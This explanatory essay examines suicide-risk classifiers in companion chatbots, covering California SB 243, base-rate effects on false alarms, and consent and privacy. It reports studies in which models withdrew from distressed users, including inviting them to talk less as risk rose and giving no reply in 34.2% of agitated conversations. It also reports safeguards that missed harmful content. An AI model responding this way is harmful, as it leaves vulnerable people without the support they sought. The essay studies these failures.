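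Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 243 has required operators of companion chatbots, which are designed to meet users' social needs, to measure suicidal ideation. The law, as printed in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, requires "evidence-based methods" but doesn't define them or name a scale. Operators must also have a protocol for responding to suicidal ideation, including referring users to crisis services.

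Under the requirement, operators must measure what users express but don't have to predict attempts, which is sensible given how poor such predictions are. But an operator could claim to comply by citing a high score on almost any benchmark, including one whose labels don't match the Columbia scale. It would be more useful to require error rates on the operator's own conversations, checked by clinicians.

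From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). That number depends on how sensitive a company's classifier is as well as on how many of its users are suicidal. A company that makes its classifier more sensitive will report more referrals even if its users haven't changed, and one that misses most cases will appear to have few users at risk. An earlier draft of the law, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, would have required regular outside audits and data on how often suicidal ideation occurred. The data would have been closer to a count of cases, and the audits might have caught some of the errors.

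### When few users are at risk

The same classifier can be nearly useless in one setting and very reliable in another. This table shows a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity applied to a million chatbot users, 0.15% of whom are at risk, and to 3,000 users of a crisis service, a third of whom are at risk.

| | Chatbot | Crisis service |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 3,000 |
| At risk | 1,500 | 1,000 |
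| At risk and flagged | 1,350 | 900 |
| At risk and missed | 150 | 100 |
| Not at risk but flagged | 9,985 | 20 |
| **Flagged users who are at risk** | **12%** | **98%** |
| **Unflagged users who are at risk** | **0.015%** | **4.8%** |

On the chatbot, only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users are at risk. Even with a specificity of 99%, the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the nearly one million users who are not at risk, which is far more people than are at risk. For half of the flags to be correct, the specificity would have to be about 99.86%. OpenAI makes the same point about its own system, comparing it to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

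In the crisis service, almost every flag is correct. But about one in 21 of the people who aren't flagged is at risk, so a counselor shouldn't assume that someone who isn't flagged is safe.

The table overstates how well the classifier would perform in the crisis service because it assumes the same specificity in both settings. Most chatbot users ask about things like recipes or homework, which are easy to rule out. People who contact a crisis service are usually distressed even if they aren't suicidal, which makes them much easier to misclassify. If specificity in the crisis service fell to 80%, the classifier would wrongly flag 400 people, and 69% of its flags would be correct.

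False alarms can also build up over time. If each user who isn't at risk had an independent 1% chance of being flagged each week, about 41% of them would be flagged at least once in a year. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, such as novelists writing about a suicidal character or nurses asking about their patients.

### Missed cases and false alarms

A missed case can mean that nobody learns a person is in danger. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, and who later died. Her case also shows that a chatbot can recognize suicidal thoughts without any person learning about them.

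OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that some content that should have been blocked got past the company's safeguards, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity.

Krishnan and colleagues warn that false alarms can also do harm by exhausting crisis services and leading to unnecessary interventions for people at low risk. Someone who gets an emergency response after saying they are tired of life may not mention such feelings again. Even a correct flag can do harm if the chatbot then stops encouraging the person to talk. Judd and colleagues had 43 therapists and trainees play clients who revealed one risk factor after another to OLMo 2, an open model. The more risk factors they revealed, the less likely the model was to invite them to keep talking, which a person in distress could experience as rejection. The study tested only this model, from 2025, and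 others may behave differently.

A poorly targeted filter can cause both kinds of harm at once. One model that Rein and colleagues tested returned no reply in 34.2% of the conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. For the chatbot in the table, the classifier raises about 7.4 false alarms for every true case it finds. Flagging is worthwhile if the benefit to one person at risk is greater than the total harm to 7.4 people who aren't. This is probably true if the chatbot asks a gentle question or shows a helpline number, but probably not if it sends the police to the person's home, since an unexpected visit can be frightening and sometimes dangerous.

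This favors responding in stages. A chatbot could use a sensitive classifier to decide when to ask about suicidal thoughts, then use the person's answers to decide whether to involve a human. The VERA-MH results suggest that many chatbots skip the first step. A crisis service can respond more strongly to each flag, because in the table it has only one false alarm for every 45 true cases.

### Consent to being classified

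People whose words researchers classify have often given only general consent, or none. Krishnan and colleagues copied public posts from a suicide forum. The people who wrote them were looking for support and probably didn't expect a psychiatrist to rate their posts. Brightside's patients accepted terms of use and a privacy policy that allowed research with their data, which is less specific than agreeing to have GPT-4 estimate their suicide risk. The six clinicians in the Brightside study did consent to take part in it.

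Classifying suicide risk on a chatbot affects the user directly. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that companies may have to monitor conversations and keep sensitive mental health information to detect suicidal ideation, which could conflict with their privacy obligations. California's law keeps personal information out of the annual reports, but those reports are only a small part of what a company might store.

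A classification can also affect later conversations. OpenAI describes "safety summaries" that carry earlier signs of risk into later chats. This could help ChatGPT detect that someone is getting worse, but a false alarm could also change how it responds to an unrelated question days later. Users could object more easily if they could see and correct these summaries.

Researchers have rarely asked people which uses they would accept. In 2016, Mikal, Hurst and Conway held focus groups with 26 Twitter users, some of whom had been diagnosed with depression. Opinions varied, but most leaned toward accepting the use of public tweets to monitor mental health across a population if researchers reported only combined results. This support for counting cases doesn't extend to assigning a risk level to a named person, and a private conversation with a chatbot is very different from a public tweet.
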